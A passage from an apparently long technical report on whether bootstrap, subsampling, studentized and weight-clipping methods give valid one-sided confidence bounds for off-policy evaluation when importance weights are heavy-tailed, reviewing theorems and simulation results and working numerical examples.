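Dalitz and Lögler compared rules for choosing the resample size m on four estimators, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each setting. With Bickel and Sakov's rule, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals approached 95% as n grew, although the selected m varied considerably between data sets. With the rule based on stable limits, coverage never reached 95%, and for one estimator it stayed around 70% even in large samples. Under that rule, m remained proportional to n, which violates the condition that m/n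 goes to zero.

None of the four tests involved a heavy-tailed average, so they are only indirect evidence about importance weights. Bickel and Sakov's rule also needs the right scaling to compare resample sizes. A wrong estimate of α may therefore lead the rule to choose a poor m, as well as making the final margin wrong.

### Extreme propensities

The closest application to importance weights comes from causal inference. Heiler and Kazak (2021), in *Valid inference for treatment effect parameters under irregular identification*, study treatment effects when some people's probability of treatment is close to zero. They prove limit theorems for inverse probability weighting, which is importance sampling with a single decision, and for doubly robust estimators. In both cases the limit is a stable law, which is normal only when α = 2, so the ordinary bootstrap can be inconsistent.

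The result for doubly robust estimators matters because even a good predictive model usually leaves the tail heavy. The weight multiplies only the prediction error, R − q̂, so a better model makes the extreme terms smaller. But outcomes usually vary even among people with the same characteristics and treatment. Unless this variation disappears as propensities approach zero, the product of weight and prediction error has the same tail index as the weight. For example, if P(e ≤ s) is proportional to √s for small s, the tail index α is 1.5 with or without the model.

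Heiler and Kazak propose an adaptive m-out-of-n bootstrap that is meant to work whether or not the limiting distribution is normal. The analyst does not have to discard people with extreme propensities or decide first whether the variance is finite. Heiler and Kazak choose m by bootstrap aggregation, which combines results from many resampled data sets.

In their simulations, the method compared favourably with conventional ones in finite samples. This is encouraging, but some of those conventional methods are inconsistent in this setting, so outperforming them does not by itself show that a 95% bound is correct 95% of the time. They also applied the method to the effect of heart catheters on survival. Ma and colleagues' test of infinite variance gave conflicting results on some data sets, including one on this treatment. Ma and colleagues note that other work on extreme propensities also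 recommends subsampling, because the weighted estimate may not have a normal limit and trimming can complicate the limit further.

### Trajectories with many steps

Researchers have used smaller resamples in problems with several decisions, but not to deal with heavy-tailed weights. *Inference for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhao, Chakraborty and Laber, 2013) applies them to rules that adjust a patient's treatment over several stages, and RDocumentation's *chooseM* describes software that selects the resample size m for such problems with a second layer of bootstrapping. The difficulty there is that choosing the best treatment involves taking a maximum, which has a kink where two treatments are equally good. Hao and colleagues used subsampling in multi-step policy evaluation to save computing time, and their estimator has no trajectory weights. Hanna and colleagues and Kostrikov and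 Nachum used full-size resamples in their coverage experiments, so their results don't show how well smaller ones would work when the weights are products of many ratios.

Smaller resamples may not restore coverage, because the rescaling step assumes that averages of m and n returns have the same distribution once each is scaled by a power of its sample size. With 50 independent Gaussian actions, the tail of the trajectory weight is t^(−α) multiplied by (ln t)^24. The logarithmic factor does not change α, but it changes so much between realistic values of m and n that rescaling by a power alone can be inaccurate.

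Smaller resamples cause a more serious problem in the two-action example. Suppose that every return is 1, so the true performance is 1, and that the analyst has ten billion 50-step trajectories. The estimate then almost always exceeds one half, and it exceeds 1 in about a fifth of data sets. If the analyst draws resamples of 10,000, only about 3% of them have an average weight above one half, as before, so the 95% quantile of the resampled averages is below one half. Because this quantile is lower than the estimate, the margin is negative and the bound lies above the estimate. The bound is then wrong whenever the estimate exceeds 1, so the error rate is at least 20% instead of 5%, whatever exponent the analyst uses for rescaling.

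Smaller resamples don't restore coverage because, by Kabluchko's theorem, the average of a smaller sample behaves as if the tail were heavier. Estimating the mean from a smaller sample is therefore a different and harder problem, not just a noisier one. If the policies and horizon are fixed, subsampling would work with enough data. But the resample size m would have to be large enough for the average weight to converge, which takes about 100 million trajectories, and the sample size n would have to be much larger still.

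A realistic data set usually contains none of the trajectories with large weights. In a typical sample of 10,000 trajectories, the average weight is 0.003. If every return is −1, the estimate is −0.003. No resampled average can be above zero, so the margin subtracted from the estimate is at most 0.003. The lower bound is therefore at least −0.006 for every choice of m and α, although the policy's true performance is −1.

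## Does studentizing restore coverage?

With smaller resamples, the analyst has to rescale the margin by a factor that depends on the tail index α, so a wrong α gives a wrong margin. The t-statistic removes this step because it divides the estimation error by a standard error that grows and shrinks with that error. But studentizing does not make the bootstrap consistent when resamples are full-size, and it can't make up for extreme returns missing from the data.

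### Why the scale cancels

Write s for the standard error of V̂, which is the sample standard deviation divided by √n. The t-statistic is T = (V̂ − V)/s, and in large samples it has the same distribution as

Σ(Xᵢ − V) / √Σ(Xᵢ − V)²

Statisticians call this ratio a self-normalized sum, which is unrelated to self-normalized importance sampling. If α is between 1 and 2, the numerator is of order aₙ, the typical size of the largest observation. The sum of squares is of order aₙ², so the denominator is also of order aₙ. The unknown scale cancels, so the ratio has a limit distribution, and the analyst can compute the ratio without knowing α.

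Slowly varying factors cancel too, including the (ln t)^24 that made rescaling inaccurate in the example with 50 Gaussian actions.

However, the limit is usually not normal. Giné, Götze and Mason (1997), in *When Is the Student t-Statistic Asymptotically Standard Normal?*, proved that T has a standard normal limit if and only if the data are in the domain of attraction of the normal law, which excludes every α below 2. Logan, Mallows and colleagues (1973), in *Limit Distributions of Self-Normalized Sums*, derived the limit for heavier tails and showed that its density depends on α and on the ratio of the right tail to the left tail.

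A pivot is a statistic whose distribution does not depend on unknown quantities, so one table of its quantiles works for every problem. Cornea and Davidson point out that T is not a pivot here, even in large samples. Studentizing removes the scale, but the distribution still depends on two unknowns, α and the skewness. Logan and colleagues also found that the limiting density is symmetric about zero between −1 and 1, however skewed the data are. The asymmetry therefore lies entirely beyond ±1, where the quantiles for a 95% bound usually are.

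### Which tail does a lower bound use?

A studentized lower bound is V̂ − c·s, where c is a multiplier such as 1.645. The bound exceeds V exactly when T exceeds c, so its error rate depends on the right tail of T.

Non-negative importance-weighted returns have a heavy right tail and no left tail, so their skewness parameter β is 1, the largest possible value. The right tail of T is short because a single huge observation increases the numerator and denominator about equally, which brings T only to about 1. With k equally large observations, T is at most about √k, so it takes at least three of them to pass 1.645. The left tail of T is long because a sample without any large observations has an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is much too small.

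The earlier example with a weight of 1,000 shows both tails. With 1,900 trajectories, T has the following distribution:

| Hits | Share of data sets | T (return +1) | T (return −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9% | −∞ | +∞ |
| 1 | 28.4% | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 27.0% | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 17.1% | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 8.1% | 1.05 | −1.05 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| 6 or more | 1.3% | 1.68 or more | −1.68 or less |

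With a return of +1, the correct multiplier for a 95% bound is about 1.05. Student's t-test uses 1.645, which is why its error rate was 1.3% in the earlier comparison. With a return of −1, no finite multiplier can reduce the error rate below 15%, because the standard error is zero whenever the rare action is missing.

Giné and colleagues give an example in which this problem persists as the sample grows. Their variable takes the values 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before. A value v has probability proportional to v^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, and a single negative value brings the mean to zero. When the sample size is about v^α, the number of observations equal to v is approximately Poisson. If there are none, the sum is too low by an amount of order v, although every observation is far smaller than v. T then goes to minus infinity. If we multiply the data by −1,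 T goes to plus infinity with the same probability, and a lower bound with any fixed multiplier fails.

This variable has a finite mean and finite moments of every order below α, but its tail does not follow a power law because it falls in ever wider steps. *Change in the Mean in the Domain of Attraction* (Csörgő, Szyszkowicz and Wang, 2006) reports that Chistyakov and Götze later confirmed that T has a non-trivial limit only if the data are in the domain of attraction of a stable law.

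### The studentized bootstrap at full size

The ordinary studentized bootstrap draws n observations from a sample of n and computes a t-statistic in each resample. Mason and Shao (2001), in *Bootstrapping the Student t-Statistic*, derived the possible limiting distributions of these t-statistics. Like T, they are asymptotically normal only if the data are in the domain of attraction of the normal law. Otherwise, their distribution depends on how much each extreme observation contributes to the sum of squares in the particular sample.

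The simplest case of their formula shows how. Suppose one observation makes up a share a² of the sum of squared deviations, and many small observations make up the rest. If the large observation is positive and appears N times in a resample, the resampled t-statistic is approximately

( a(N − 1) + √(1 − a²)·Z ) / √( a²N + 1 − a² )

where N is a Poisson variable with mean 1 and Z is standard normal. The 95% quantile of this expression is the multiplier c:

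| Largest observation's share of the sum of squares | c if it is positive | c if it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.16 | 4.1 |

The multiplier sensibly falls when the extreme is positive and rises when it is negative, whereas the t-test's multiplier is fixed. But if α is below 2, both the share and the multiplier still vary between data sets however large n becomes, because studentizing cancels the overall scale of the extremes but not their relative sizes. The multiplier also can't adjust for negative extremes unless the data contain at least one.

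*On Bootstrap Estimation of the Distribution of the Studentized Mean* (Hall and LePage) seems to offer a much better result. It proves that the bootstrap distribution of the studentized mean T is consistent under conditions that require little more than a finite mean. The data need not be in any domain of attraction, and T need not have a limiting distribution, because the theorem compares the bootstrap distribution directly with the distribution of T at the same n.

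However, the theorem applies to resamples smaller than the original sample. As Csörgő and Rosalsky (2003) state it in *A Survey of Limit Laws for Bootstrapped Sums*, the resample size m must go to infinity while m/n goes to zero, and almost sure convergence also requires m·ln(n)/n to go to zero. They describe the other conditions as unusual and note that these imply a finite moment of some order above 1. The theorem therefore does not justify the studentized bootstrap as analysts normally use it, with m = n.

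The condition on m also allows subsets so large that they share most of the same extreme values. For example, Romano and Wolf mention Arcones and Giné's suggestion of roughly n/ln(ln n), which is 65 observations out of 100 and about 4,500 out of 10,000.

### Subsampling the t-statistic

Romano and Wolf's method needs no estimate of α:

1. Draw m of the n importance-weighted returns without replacement, and compute their average V̂ⱼ and standard error sⱼ.
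2. Compute tⱼ = (V̂ⱼ − V̂)/sⱼ.
3. Repeat many times and find the 95% quantile of the tⱼ. Call it c.
4. Report V̂ − c·s, with s from the full sample.

T needs no rescaling because it has the same limit at sample sizes m and n. As before, m/n must go to zero so that centring on V̂ instead of V has no effect in the limit. The proof also requires the limiting distribution of the suitably scaled standard error to have no probability mass at zero. This holds for every α between 1 and 2, but a subsample's standard error can easily be zero when most importance weights are zero.

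Romano and Wolf tested two-sided 95% intervals on samples of 100, with 1,000 repetitions. Their Pareto data most closely match non-negative importance-weighted returns because they are positive and have a power-law right tail. An equal-tailed interval combines two one-sided 97.5% bounds, while a symmetric interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate.

| α | Subsampled t, equal-tailed | Subsampled t, symmetric | Subsampled mean with estimated α, equal-tailed | Normal approximation |
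|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 90% | 92% | 82% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 88% | 74% | 68% |
| 1.1 | 64% | 61% | 41% | 24% |

Studentizing improved coverage at every α, but it was still below 95%. Romano and Wolf conclude that heavy-tailed data need far larger samples than data with finite variance. The coverage figures combine misses at both ends of the interval. Since the data are skewed to the right, most misses probably came from upper limits that were too low, which would not affect a lower bound.

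Romano and Wolf's results for symmetric stable data are more informative about one-sided errors, because both ends of an equal-tailed interval then fail equally often. At α = 1.5 the interval's coverage was 79%, so each end failed about 10.5% of the time instead of the nominal 2.5%. At α = 1.1 each end failed about 17% of the time. Symmetric intervals had 96% and 97% coverage in the same two cases, and Romano and Wolf prefer them overall. But a safety test needs a one-sided bound, and a symmetric interval guarantees only the total error at both ends.

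The 50-step, two-action example shows what studentizing can and can't do when the largest weights are missing. With every return equal to −1 and a typical sample of 10,000 trajectories, subsampling the mean gave a bound of at least −0.006 for every m, although the true performance is −1. The studentized bounds are:

| Subsample size m | Multiplier c | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 7,600 | −16 |
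| 1,000 | about 100 | −0.22, wrong |

With m = 100, the best-matched trajectory in the subsamples that determine c takes the first action only 32 times. Those subsamples have standard errors of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, but their averages differ from V̂ by 0.003, so the t-statistics are enormous. This shows that small samples badly underestimate their own error, but the resulting bound is far below any possible return. With m = 1,000 the bound is wrong, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which m to trust.

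### Flipping signs instead of resampling

Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, keep every observation exactly once and randomize only the signs of the deviations. Each bootstrap value is

Xᵢ* = V̂ + (Xᵢ − V̂)wᵢ, where wᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

The lower bound is V̂ minus the 95% quantile of the average of (Xᵢ − V̂)wᵢ. The method uses full-size samples and needs neither α nor a choice of m.

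This bootstrap estimates the distribution of the error given the sizes of the deviations |Xᵢ − V|, with only their signs unknown, rather than the overall distribution. The estimated distribution differs between data sets, but the bound still has the right error rate in large samples because it has that rate given any set of sizes. If the sample happens to contain no huge deviations, the interval can be short.

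This requires data that are symmetric about their mean and multipliers that are random signs. Cavaliere and colleagues show that normally distributed multipliers fail when the variance is infinite, as do the unequal two-point multipliers that are popular for data with finite variance.

The simulations used symmetric stable data, with samples of 20 to 500 and 50,000 runs per setting. One setting had 100 observations and α = 0.75, a heavier tail than importance weights can have. In that setting, nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap covered the centre 90% of the time, and those from the wild bootstrap covered it 96% of the time. The wild bootstrap's median interval was about 4% as long as an exact interval based on the unconditional distribution.

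The theorem does not apply to non-negative importance-weighted returns because their distribution is far from symmetric. In the example with 1,900 trajectories and a weight of 1,000, the wild bootstrap's lower bound is wrong in 1.3% of data sets when the return is +1 and in 15% when it is −1, the same rates as for Student's t-test. When the data contain no hits, every deviation is zero, so changing the signs has no effect.

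Doubly robust estimators are a more promising use. Their correction terms, w(R − q̂), are symmetric about zero if the model's prediction errors are symmetric at every weight. This is a strong assumption, and a model that is too optimistic about rare actions violates it. When symmetry holds, a related test that flips the signs of Xᵢ − b, where b is the hypothesized mean, is exact at any sample size. Cavaliere and colleagues consider it impractical for confidence intervals because the analyst has to repeat it for many values of b. But a safety test has only one baseline, so the analyst needs to run it for only one value of b.

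### Simulating from a stable law

Cornea and Davidson also keep the full sample size, but they draw new samples from a stable law instead of from the data. For a lower bound, their parametric bootstrap works as follows.

1. Compute V̂ and s from the data.
2. Estimate α with the Hill estimator, and estimate β by comparing the sizes of the two tails.
3. Draw n values from a stable law with these two parameters, mean zero and scale 1.
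4. Compute the t-statistic of the simulated sample, using its known mean of zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, take the 95% quantile c of the simulated t-statistics, and report V̂ − c·s.

The data need not follow a stable law, because T has the same limiting distribution for all data with the same α and β. The mean and scale don't matter because T cancels them. Each simulated sample has new extremes rather than repeating or omitting the observed ones. Cornea and Davidson prove that the method is consistent when α is between 1 and 2. Its accuracy depends mainly on the estimates of α and β, which generally converge more slowly than 1/√n.

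Cornea and Davidson compared the method with smaller resamples, using samples of 100, 400 and 1,000 drawn from stable laws and Student's t-distributions with α of 1.1, 1.5 or 1.9. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each setting and took 399 bootstrap draws from each data set. They used Bickel and Sakov's rule to choose the resample size, m. They measured the error in rejection probability, which is the share of data sets in which a test rejects the true mean, minus the nominal share.

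For symmetric data with α = 1.5, the parametric bootstrap performed very well with only 100 observations. The m-out-of-n bootstrap and subsampling did not, and in further simulations with symmetric stable data, no choice of m worked well in samples much smaller than 2,000. With fully skewed data and α = 1.5, studentizing improved the methods that use smaller resamples, but they were still not the best.

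The worst results came from fully skewed data with α = 1.1 and 1,000 observations. (In the earlier Gaussian example, α is 1.1 when the target policy has 11 times the behaviour policy's variance.) Errors in rejection probability reached 0.7 and were close to 0.4 for the m-out-of-n bootstrap and subsampling of the t-statistic. An error of 0.7 means that a test meant to reject the true mean at most 30% of the time rejected it at least 70% of the time. The tests also had little power to detect a false mean.

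These tests reject when T is far to the *left*, meaning the estimate looks significantly below the hypothesized mean. For right-skewed data, a false rejection corresponds to an upper bound that is too low. The 0.7 error rate therefore does not apply to a lower bound on non-negative returns, which uses the other tail. It does apply to a lower bound when the extreme returns are negative, because multiplying the data by −1 swaps the tails. It also applies to an upper bound on a policy's violation rate if the weighted violations have the same kind of right tail.

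Estimating α is especially difficult near 1, where a small error shifts the distribution substantially. A fully skewed stable law has most of its probability roughly tan(πα/2) scale units from its mean, which is −6.3 units at α = 1.1 but only −3.1 at α = 1.2. If the true index is 1.1 and the analyst estimates 1.2, the simulated t-statistics will be much less negative than the real one, and the test will reject the true mean far too often.

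Cornea and Davidson blame imprecise estimates of α and β for the poor results. They conjecture that no reliable method exists when α is close to 1, but suggest that better estimators of β may be possible. In off-policy evaluation with non-negative returns, the analyst doesn't need to estimate β, because a power-law tail only on the right means β = 1. The more serious error, in estimating α, remains. The method also assumes that the recorded data already show the true tail. The 50-step sample violates this assumption, since its Hill estimate of 1/α was 2.1. This corresponds to an α of about 0.5, which is outside the range the theory covers.

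### Bounding the median

The median is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators* (Banerjee and Chakrabarty, 2025) proves that the m-out-of-n bootstrap of the studentized median has a standard normal limit if m/n goes to zero, some moment of positive order is finite, and the density is positive and smooth enough near the median. This holds even if the mean and variance are infinite. Under slightly stronger conditions, the gap from the normal distribution shrinks like 1/√m.

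Importance weights always meet the moment condition, because their mean is 1. Banerjee and Chakrabarty show that some such condition is necessary by giving an example in which P(|X| > t) falls only like 1/ln t and the bootstrap variance of the median becomes infinite. The density condition is more restrictive for policies with discrete actions. In the 50-step example, the weight has only 51 possible values, so it has no density at the median.

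One extension of the central limit theorem covers Markov chains that repeatedly return to a state from which they start afresh, and it has been applied to the median reward in recorded decision processes. The theory uses unweighted medians, so it describes the process that produced the data. If the behaviour policy collected the data, the result bounds that policy's median reward, not the target policy's.

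Applying the method to importance-weighted returns would not fix this. The mean of wR equals the target policy's performance V, but the median of wR has no similar link to performance. In the 50-step example with every return equal to 1, the median of wR is 8 × 10⁻¹², while the target policy's mean and median returns are both 1.

Even a correct bound on the target policy's median return would not bound its mean. A policy that returns 1 in 99% of trajectories and −1,000 in the rest has a median return of 1 and a mean of about −9. The median is easier to bound because rare disasters barely affect it, but a safety test is often supposed to detect those disasters.

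## Can a different estimator make the bootstrap valid?

Smaller resamples and studentizing change only how the analyst measures the error of the heavy-tailed average. The analyst can instead bootstrap an estimator with a lighter tail. The bootstrap is consistent for several such estimators, but most of them are biased. The bootstrap measures an estimate's variability, not its bias, so a lower bound is safe only if the bias makes the estimate too low or is small compared with the margin.

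### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight w by min(w, c) for some limit c. If returns are bounded, the clipped terms have finite variance, and for a fixed c the bootstrap is consistent. However, the estimate now converges to the clipped mean V_c = E[min(w, c)R], which differs from the target policy's performance by

V − V_c = E[(w − c)⁺ R]

where (w − c)⁺ is the part of the weight above c. If returns cannot be negative, this difference can't be negative either, so any correct lower bound on V_c is also a correct lower bound on V. If returns are negative, V_c lies above V and the bias eats into the bound's margin.

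The earlier weights with P(W > t) = (3t)^(−1.5) show how fast that happens. The table assumes 10,000 trajectories with the same return, a nominal error rate of 5%, and a normal approximation for the clipped average.

| Limit c | Size of the bias | Standard error | Error rate (return +1) | Error rate (return −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.012 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 30 | 0.070 | 0.017 | almost 0 | over 99% |
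| 100 | 0.038 | 0.025 | below 0.1% | about 45% |

More data makes the last column worse. With c = 100 and a million trajectories, the standard error falls to 0.0025 while the bias stays at 0.038, so the bound is almost always wrong. The bootstrap correctly bounds the estimator's expected value, but that value differs from the policy's performance by the bias.

If returns are rescaled to be non-negative before clipping, clipping cannot raise the estimator's mean, because it effectively replaces whatever it removes with the worst possible return, R₋. This makes the bound looser, especially over long horizons. In the 50-step, two-action example with every return equal to 1, clipping the weights at 100 lowers the mean from 1 to 0.008. The bound is then safe, but no amount of data can raise it to a useful level.

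An analyst who tries several limits and reports the highest bound is also using the data to choose, which raises the error rate just as choosing among policies does.

### Trimming and putting the bias back

Trimming drops the terms with large weights. *Estimation and Inference for Moments of Ratios* (Sasaki, 2017) cites a well-known proposal to drop everyone whose propensity is below 0.1. Suppose P(e ≤ s) = √s, which gives a tail index α of 1.5. That rule then discards 32% of the population, and if every outcome is 1, the estimate converges to 0.68 instead of 1.

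A limit that loosens as the data grow avoids a permanent bias. Ma and Wang (2020), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, work out what happens to the weighted average when α is between 1 and 2. The result depends on how the largest weight that survives trimming compares with the typical largest weight in the whole sample:

| Largest weight kept | Limit distribution |
|---|---|
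| Far above the typical largest weight | The same stable law as without trimming |
| About the same size | Neither stable nor normal |
| Far below it | Normal |

In the last case Mammen's theorem applies, so the ordinary bootstrap is consistent for the trimmed mean. That mean has a bias of approximately −μP(e ≤ b), where b is the smallest propensity kept and μ is the average outcome of treated people with propensities near zero. The bias shrinks as b does, but a confidence bound requires it to be small *relative to the standard error*, and under heavy trimming it isn't.

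Minimizing the mean squared error does not help. Ma and Wang show that the best threshold by that measure satisfies

b · P(e ≤ b) = μ₂ / (2nμ²)

where μ₂ is the average squared outcome near zero propensity. This falls in the middle row of the table, where the limit is not normal and the bias never becomes negligible. In the example with P(e ≤ s) = √s and 10,000 people, b is 0.0014. About 370 people have a propensity below that, but they are so unlikely to receive the treatment that in 85% of data sets the rule removes no treated person at all. The bias is still 0.7 standard errors. With outcomes of −1, that would raise a 5% error rate to about 18% even if the estimate were normal.

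Their remedy has three steps. The analyst first trims observations whose propensities fall below a threshold. Next, the analyst fits a low-order polynomial to the outcomes of treated people with small propensities, and gives everyone below the threshold the outcome the curve predicts. Finally, the analyst subsamples the t-statistic, repeating the trimming and the correction in each subsample. They prove that the subsampled distribution is consistent for a wide range of thresholds, whether or not the variance is infinite. In their simulations, subsamples of size n/ln(n), or about 1,090 out of 10,000, performed reasonably well.

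The proof requires the average outcome to vary smoothly with the propensity all the way down to zero. Sasaki's correction also relies on smoothness, and allows heavier trimming when the relationship is smoother. This is a strong assumption for a safety test. If doctors avoid a drug in the patients it would harm, outcomes may get much worse where the propensity is lowest, and a curve fitted to the other patients would miss the decline. Ma and Wang warn that the correction becomes unreliable extrapolation when many people have propensities at or very near zero.

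Chaudhuri and Hill (2024), in *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects*, trim by the size of the weighted outcome instead of the propensity. This removes the extreme terms directly, so they need to drop only one observation out of 100, or two out of 1,000. In their simulations, trimming by a covariate had to remove 43 out of 100 to do about as well. The trimmed average has a normal limit, but they prove that if α is below 2 and the distribution is asymmetric, its bias grows without bound relative to its standard error.

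They estimate that bias from the tail itself. If P(W > t) is close to d·t^(−α) and the analyst drops the k largest of n values, the missing part of the mean is approximately

(α/(α − 1)) · d^(1/α) · (k/n)^(1 − 1/α)

When α = 1.5, dropping the two largest of 1,000 weights removes 0.13 from a mean of 1. The correction for this loss is sensitive to the estimate of α. Suppose the analyst estimates the tail from the 50 largest weights, and the 50th largest is 2.5, its typical size. The correction is then 0.07 if the estimated α is 1.8, and 0.43 if it is 1.2.

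In Chaudhuri and Hill's simulations with mild asymmetry, α = 1.25 and 100 observations, dropping one observation and correcting for its removal reduced the root mean squared error from 0.95 to 0.26. The estimate's distribution was much closer to normal, but its distance from normality was still more than twice the critical value of a standard test. With symmetric data, the same α and 250 observations, a two-sided 5% test rejected the true value 1.1% of the time without trimming and 5.4% with it. These figures are weaker evidence than coverage results because Chaudhuri and Hill divided each estimate by the root mean squared error across all 10,000 simulated samples, which an analyst with one data set doesn't have. They also didn't use a bootstrap.

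Both corrections are designed for two-sided inference. For a lower bound on non-negative returns, the analyst can leave the correction out, because trimming already biases the estimate downward. Adding the correction raises the bound by an amount that depends on a difficult estimate.

### Shorter products for long horizons

Clipping and trimming treat the weight as given. Over many steps, it is better to avoid multiplying so many ratios in the first place. Suppose that each step of the 50-step example pays a reward of 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the target policy's performance is 1. With 10,000 trajectories, the standard errors are:

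| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 2,350 |
| Per-decision | 157 |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect model | 38 |
| State-density ratios, if the state counts the first actions so far | 157 |
| State-density ratios, if the state never changes | 0.0015 |

**Per-decision weights** multiply each reward by only the importance ratios up to that step, so early rewards have lighter tails. The last reward is still multiplied by the full product, so the tail index is usually the same. These weights add no new bias. Discounting helps because the second moment of the weighted reward at step t is proportional to (1.64γ²)^t, which shrinks over time if γ is below 0.78.

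The per-decision form also lets us clip by time, keeping only the early rewards. By Kabluchko's second threshold, 10,000 trajectories are enough for a normal limit over roughly the first 15 steps. If later rewards can't be negative, a bootstrap lower bound on the first 15 rewards is also a lower bound on the whole return. In this example the bound could not exceed about 0.3, which is still far better than 0.008.

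**Doubly robust estimators** correct the model's prediction at every step. With v̂ and q̂ for the predictions as before, and w₁:ₜ for the product of the first t ratios, the estimate from one trajectory without discounting is

v̂(s₁) + Σ w₁:ₜ · (rₜ + v̂(sₜ₊₁) − q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

As with a single decision, even a perfect model doesn't normally change the tail index. The standard error with a perfect model is still 38 times the policy's performance here.

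A doubly robust estimator changes the error in a typical sample. The long products of weights are almost always missing from the sample, so nothing corrects the model's predictions for late steps. If the model predicts 0.03 per step instead of the true 0.02, its estimate is 1.5. The data can correct only about the first 25 steps, so a typical doubly robust estimate is near 1.25. The estimator is unbiased over repeated samples, but in most of them it keeps about half of the model's overestimate. Kostrikov and Nachum found that on their simulated robot tasks, bootstrapped doubly robust intervals were even worse than those from importance sampling.

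**State-density ratios** replace the product by a single ratio, which says how much more often the target policy reaches a state and action at step t than the behaviour policy does. Hao and colleagues refer to this family of methods as marginalized importance sampling. The ratio is the average of the product over all the ways of getting there:

E[w₁:ₜ | sₜ, aₜ] = (target policy's probability of (sₜ, aₜ)) / (behaviour policy's probability of (sₜ, aₜ))

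Averaging never increases the second moment, but how much it reduces it depends on the environment. If the state never changes, each reward is weighted only by its own ratio, 1.8 or 0.2, which gives the last row of the table. If the state counts how often the agent has taken the first action, it determines the whole product, so averaging changes nothing and the standard error is the same as for the per-decision estimator. Averaging also doesn't remove heavy tails within one step. For a single Gaussian action with α = 1.5, the density ratio is the same as the ordinary weight.

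The analyst knows the action probabilities of both policies but usually not how often each policy reaches each state, and so has to estimate the ratios from the data. This adds a new source of error, because a systematic error in the estimated ratios biases the result.

### Estimators without trajectory weights

The direct method goes further and drops the weights. Instead of fitting a model of the environment, the analyst can use fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the last step. For each recorded transition it computes a target value,

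y = r + Σ π(a|s′) · Q̂ₜ₊₁(s′, a), summed over the actions a

and then fits a function Q̂ₜ(s, a) to these values by regression. The estimate of V is the average of Q̂₁ over starting states, with actions drawn from the target policy. With a finite table of states and actions, the two versions give the same answer.

Kostrikov and Nachum prove in their first theorem that the basic bootstrap is valid for this estimate if rewards are bounded and there is some ε > 0 such that every state-action pair the target policy can reach has probability above ε in the data. Coverage then approaches the nominal level with an error of order 1/√n, for one-sided bounds as well. They show that the influence of a single observation is at most of the order of the state-action density ratio, which cannot exceed 1/ε, so the theorem does not involve the product of 50 ratios.

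Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 1/ε pairs can each have probability above ε, so the condition rules out tasks where the policy can reach infinitely many states. Kostrikov and Nachum say it almost never holds with continuous states or actions. The theorem also assumes that transitions are independent draws.

Their second theorem shows that bounded density ratios are not enough for the proof to work. In the counterexample, there is only one possible action, and a starting state leads to one of infinitely many states, the n-th with probability proportional to 1/n². The data come from the target policy itself, so every density ratio is exactly 1. The method has to make some assumption about any state that is missing from the data, and it drops that assumption entirely once a single record of the state appears. However much data there is, some states are rare enough that a tiny change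 in the data distribution makes the estimate jump.

The standard proof that the bootstrap works requires an estimate that responds almost linearly to small changes in the data distribution (Hadamard differentiability), and this one doesn't. The bootstrap bound could still be right in this example, because, as Kostrikov and Nachum note, nobody knows necessary conditions for the bootstrap in general.

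Their third theorem restores differentiability by blending the data with a fixed prior assumption. If a pair has a share d of the data, the estimated reward becomes

(d · average recorded reward + κ · prior reward) / (d + κ)

and they treat the transition probabilities likewise. With any fixed κ > 0, the bootstrap is valid whatever the overlap. But the interval is now for the performance in the blended model, which is not the true one.

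In the earlier example, the behaviour policy takes an action once in 1,000 decisions, and the action always returns −1. With κ = 0.01 and a prior reward of 0, the blended reward is −0.001/0.011 = −0.09. As the data grow, the lower bound converges to −0.09, and a theorem guarantees that it has the right error rate for that value, but not for the true reward of −1. If the prior were equal to the worst possible reward, the bias could only lower the estimate, which is safe for a lower bound. R₋ does the same in the rescaled estimator.

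With neural networks, the prior is harder to choose. Kostrikov and Nachum used weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and so pulls predictions towards what the network's structure implies. Without weight decay, some fitted-Q intervals fell outside the plotted range and the model-based intervals diverged. But some intervals computed with it missed the true value for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They attribute these misses to bias from strong regularization.

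Hao and colleagues prove a stronger result for fitted Q-evaluation with linear functions of a fixed set of features. Their theorem allows for dependence within episodes and has two main conditions:

- The data vary in every direction of the feature space, so that the regression has a unique solution.
- The features can represent the reward exactly, and also the expected next-step value of any function that they can represent. This is known as policy completeness.

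The estimate then has a normal limit, with the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can achieve in this setting, and the bootstrap distribution converges to the same limit. For a finite table with a separate model for each step, the variance is

Σ E[ (density ratio at step t)² · (prediction error at step t)² ], for t = 1, …, T

This is a sum over steps, whereas ordinary importance sampling uses a product. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends the consistency result from linear to differentiable functions.

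In Hao and colleagues' Cliff Walking experiments, coverage of nominal 90% intervals was too low with ten episodes but approached 90% as episodes accumulated. They recommend the method for more than about 50 episodes. That advice suits their task, where the behaviour policy was the target policy or a slightly randomized version of a near-optimal one, but it would not suit the action that occurs once in 1,000 decisions. When the data don't include that action, the direct method uses its prior assumption in every resample. If that assumption is 0 and the truth is −1, the bound from 200 trajectories is wrong in 82% of data sets, the same rate as with importance sampling.

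### A bias that every resample repeats

Even with plenty of data, a direct-method bound can fail because the model has the wrong form. Let F be the rule that turns data into an estimate, and F∞ the value it approaches with unlimited data. The error of the estimate splits into two parts:

F(data) − V = [F(data) − F∞] + [F∞ − V]

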